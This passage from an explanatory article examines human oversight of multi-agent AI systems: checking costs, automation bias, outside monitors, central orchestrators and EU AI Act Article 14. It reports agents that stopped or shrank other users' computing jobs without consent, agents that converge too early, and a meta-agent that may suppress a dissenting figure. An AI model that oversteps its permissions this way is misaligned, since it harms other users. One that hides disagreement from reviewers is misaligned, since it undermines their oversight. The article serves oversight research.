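Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them with HANSEL. When they were right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with ordinary source links. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

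In the debt example, such a link would take the analyst to the table, with the words "in thousands" above the highlighted figure. But the analyst would then rely on another model to select the relevant pages from the trace. Zhang and colleagues found that this model identified 86% of the pages that contained evidence, and that about a fifth of the pages it selected contained none.

Links also can't lead to evidence that no worker used, so the analyst would find nothing about the credit line. A list of assumptions might include "the company has no other source of cash", but only if the model that writes the list identifies this as an assumption.

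### Checking at the system's speed

People can't recheck everything a large system produces. At 130 seconds per answer, checking the reports of 300 workers would take almost 11 hours. The analyst could check a random sample of 20 in about 43 minutes. If 15 of the 300 reports were wrong, the sample would have a 65% chance of containing at least one of them.

Sampling can therefore show that a system makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to find a specific one. The chance that the sample includes the incorrect debt report is less than 7%. The analyst would do better to check the few figures the answer depends on. For the debt figure, this means opening one page of the filing, which takes much less time than repeating the work.

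People may also become less able to recheck the work. Reid and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it is usually right, and of skill loss among people who supervise work they no longer do. Their example is a project manager who approves an AI agent's technical design because it fits the schedule and the budget, but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge whether it is secure. They add that people may lose the usual path to expertise if agents take over junior jobs. Analysts who have never read a filing may not know to check the units.

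### Disagreement and outside monitors

Disagreement between workers helps reviewers with little time decide where to look. If one of four workers reports a different debt figure and the meta-agent passes on only the majority's figure, the analyst has no reason to doubt it. The meta-agent could show the conflict by adding one sentence to the report.

Pitre and colleagues recommend that systems preserve minority answers. In their group discussions, agents agreed too early in 71% of failed cases and 20% of successful ones. Many of the errors appeared in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers, so a system should record the answers before that round. The study didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see the disagreement. Workers that share a model may also make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to report.

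A monitor outside the meta-agent can also look for problems. One such monitor, described by He and colleagues, reads the messages and tool calls as the system runs. It maps which agent did what, and can warn people or step in when something looks wrong. The researchers tried it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, but two case studies can't show how many errors it would miss. The monitor is also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the workers, such as misreading a table.

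Pitre and colleagues trained a simpler monitor, which doesn't read the messages. It uses signs such as how often agents disagree or change their answers to predict whether a group will agree too early in the next round. They report that such monitors catch nearly all of these cases. Their usefulness also depends on the number of false alarms, since people soon stop responding to a monitor that warns them constantly.

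### The case for a single checkpoint

Concentrating decisions in one agent can also make a system easier to oversee. A meta-agent with eight workers has eight connections to log, while nine agents that can all message each other have 36. The plan, assignments and approvals are all in the meta-agent's record. People can also intervene in one place, although pausing the meta-agent may not stop workers that are already running.

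A central agent can prevent some problems that arise in a group of equals. When they shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. They couldn't have done this in a team where only the lead could change jobs. Reid and colleagues also think agents are more likely to reinforce each other's errors without a central controller.

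A central agent is still harder to audit than a fixed sequence of steps. He et al. point out that an orchestrator may take a different route on every run, so investigators have to reconstruct what happened. With a fixed sequence, they can compare each step with what should have happened.

The claim that a single checkpoint makes responsibility clear is less convincing. The teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had a central project manager, but often nobody took charge of safety. The teams improved most when one agent had explicit responsibility for the whole system, the authority to change it, and a written safety standard.

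Agents can be responsible for parts of a task, but Reid and colleagues stress that they are not accountable for their actions, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the result. For the debt report, the bank could name an analyst to approve the plan, open the source of each decisive figure and sign the final version.

A central agent can both hide errors and serve as a useful checkpoint. A central record makes it easier to trace an error once someone suspects it, but a confident report gives people little reason to suspect one. The benefit of the record therefore depends on people checking some results that look correct.

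### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

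- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The article doesn't mention meta-agents or require that people be able to read every trace. But an analyst who sees only "$480,000" would struggle to interpret the figure correctly or know when to override it. A stop button wouldn't help either, because nothing in the report would give the analyst a reason to press it.

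Article 14 applies to a multi-agent system only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individual people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. A system that helps a bank decide on a person's loan could therefore fall under Article 14, but the question about a company's debt is outside that entry.

Under the Act as published in 2024, these rules apply to the uses on its list from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies need to check the version in force.
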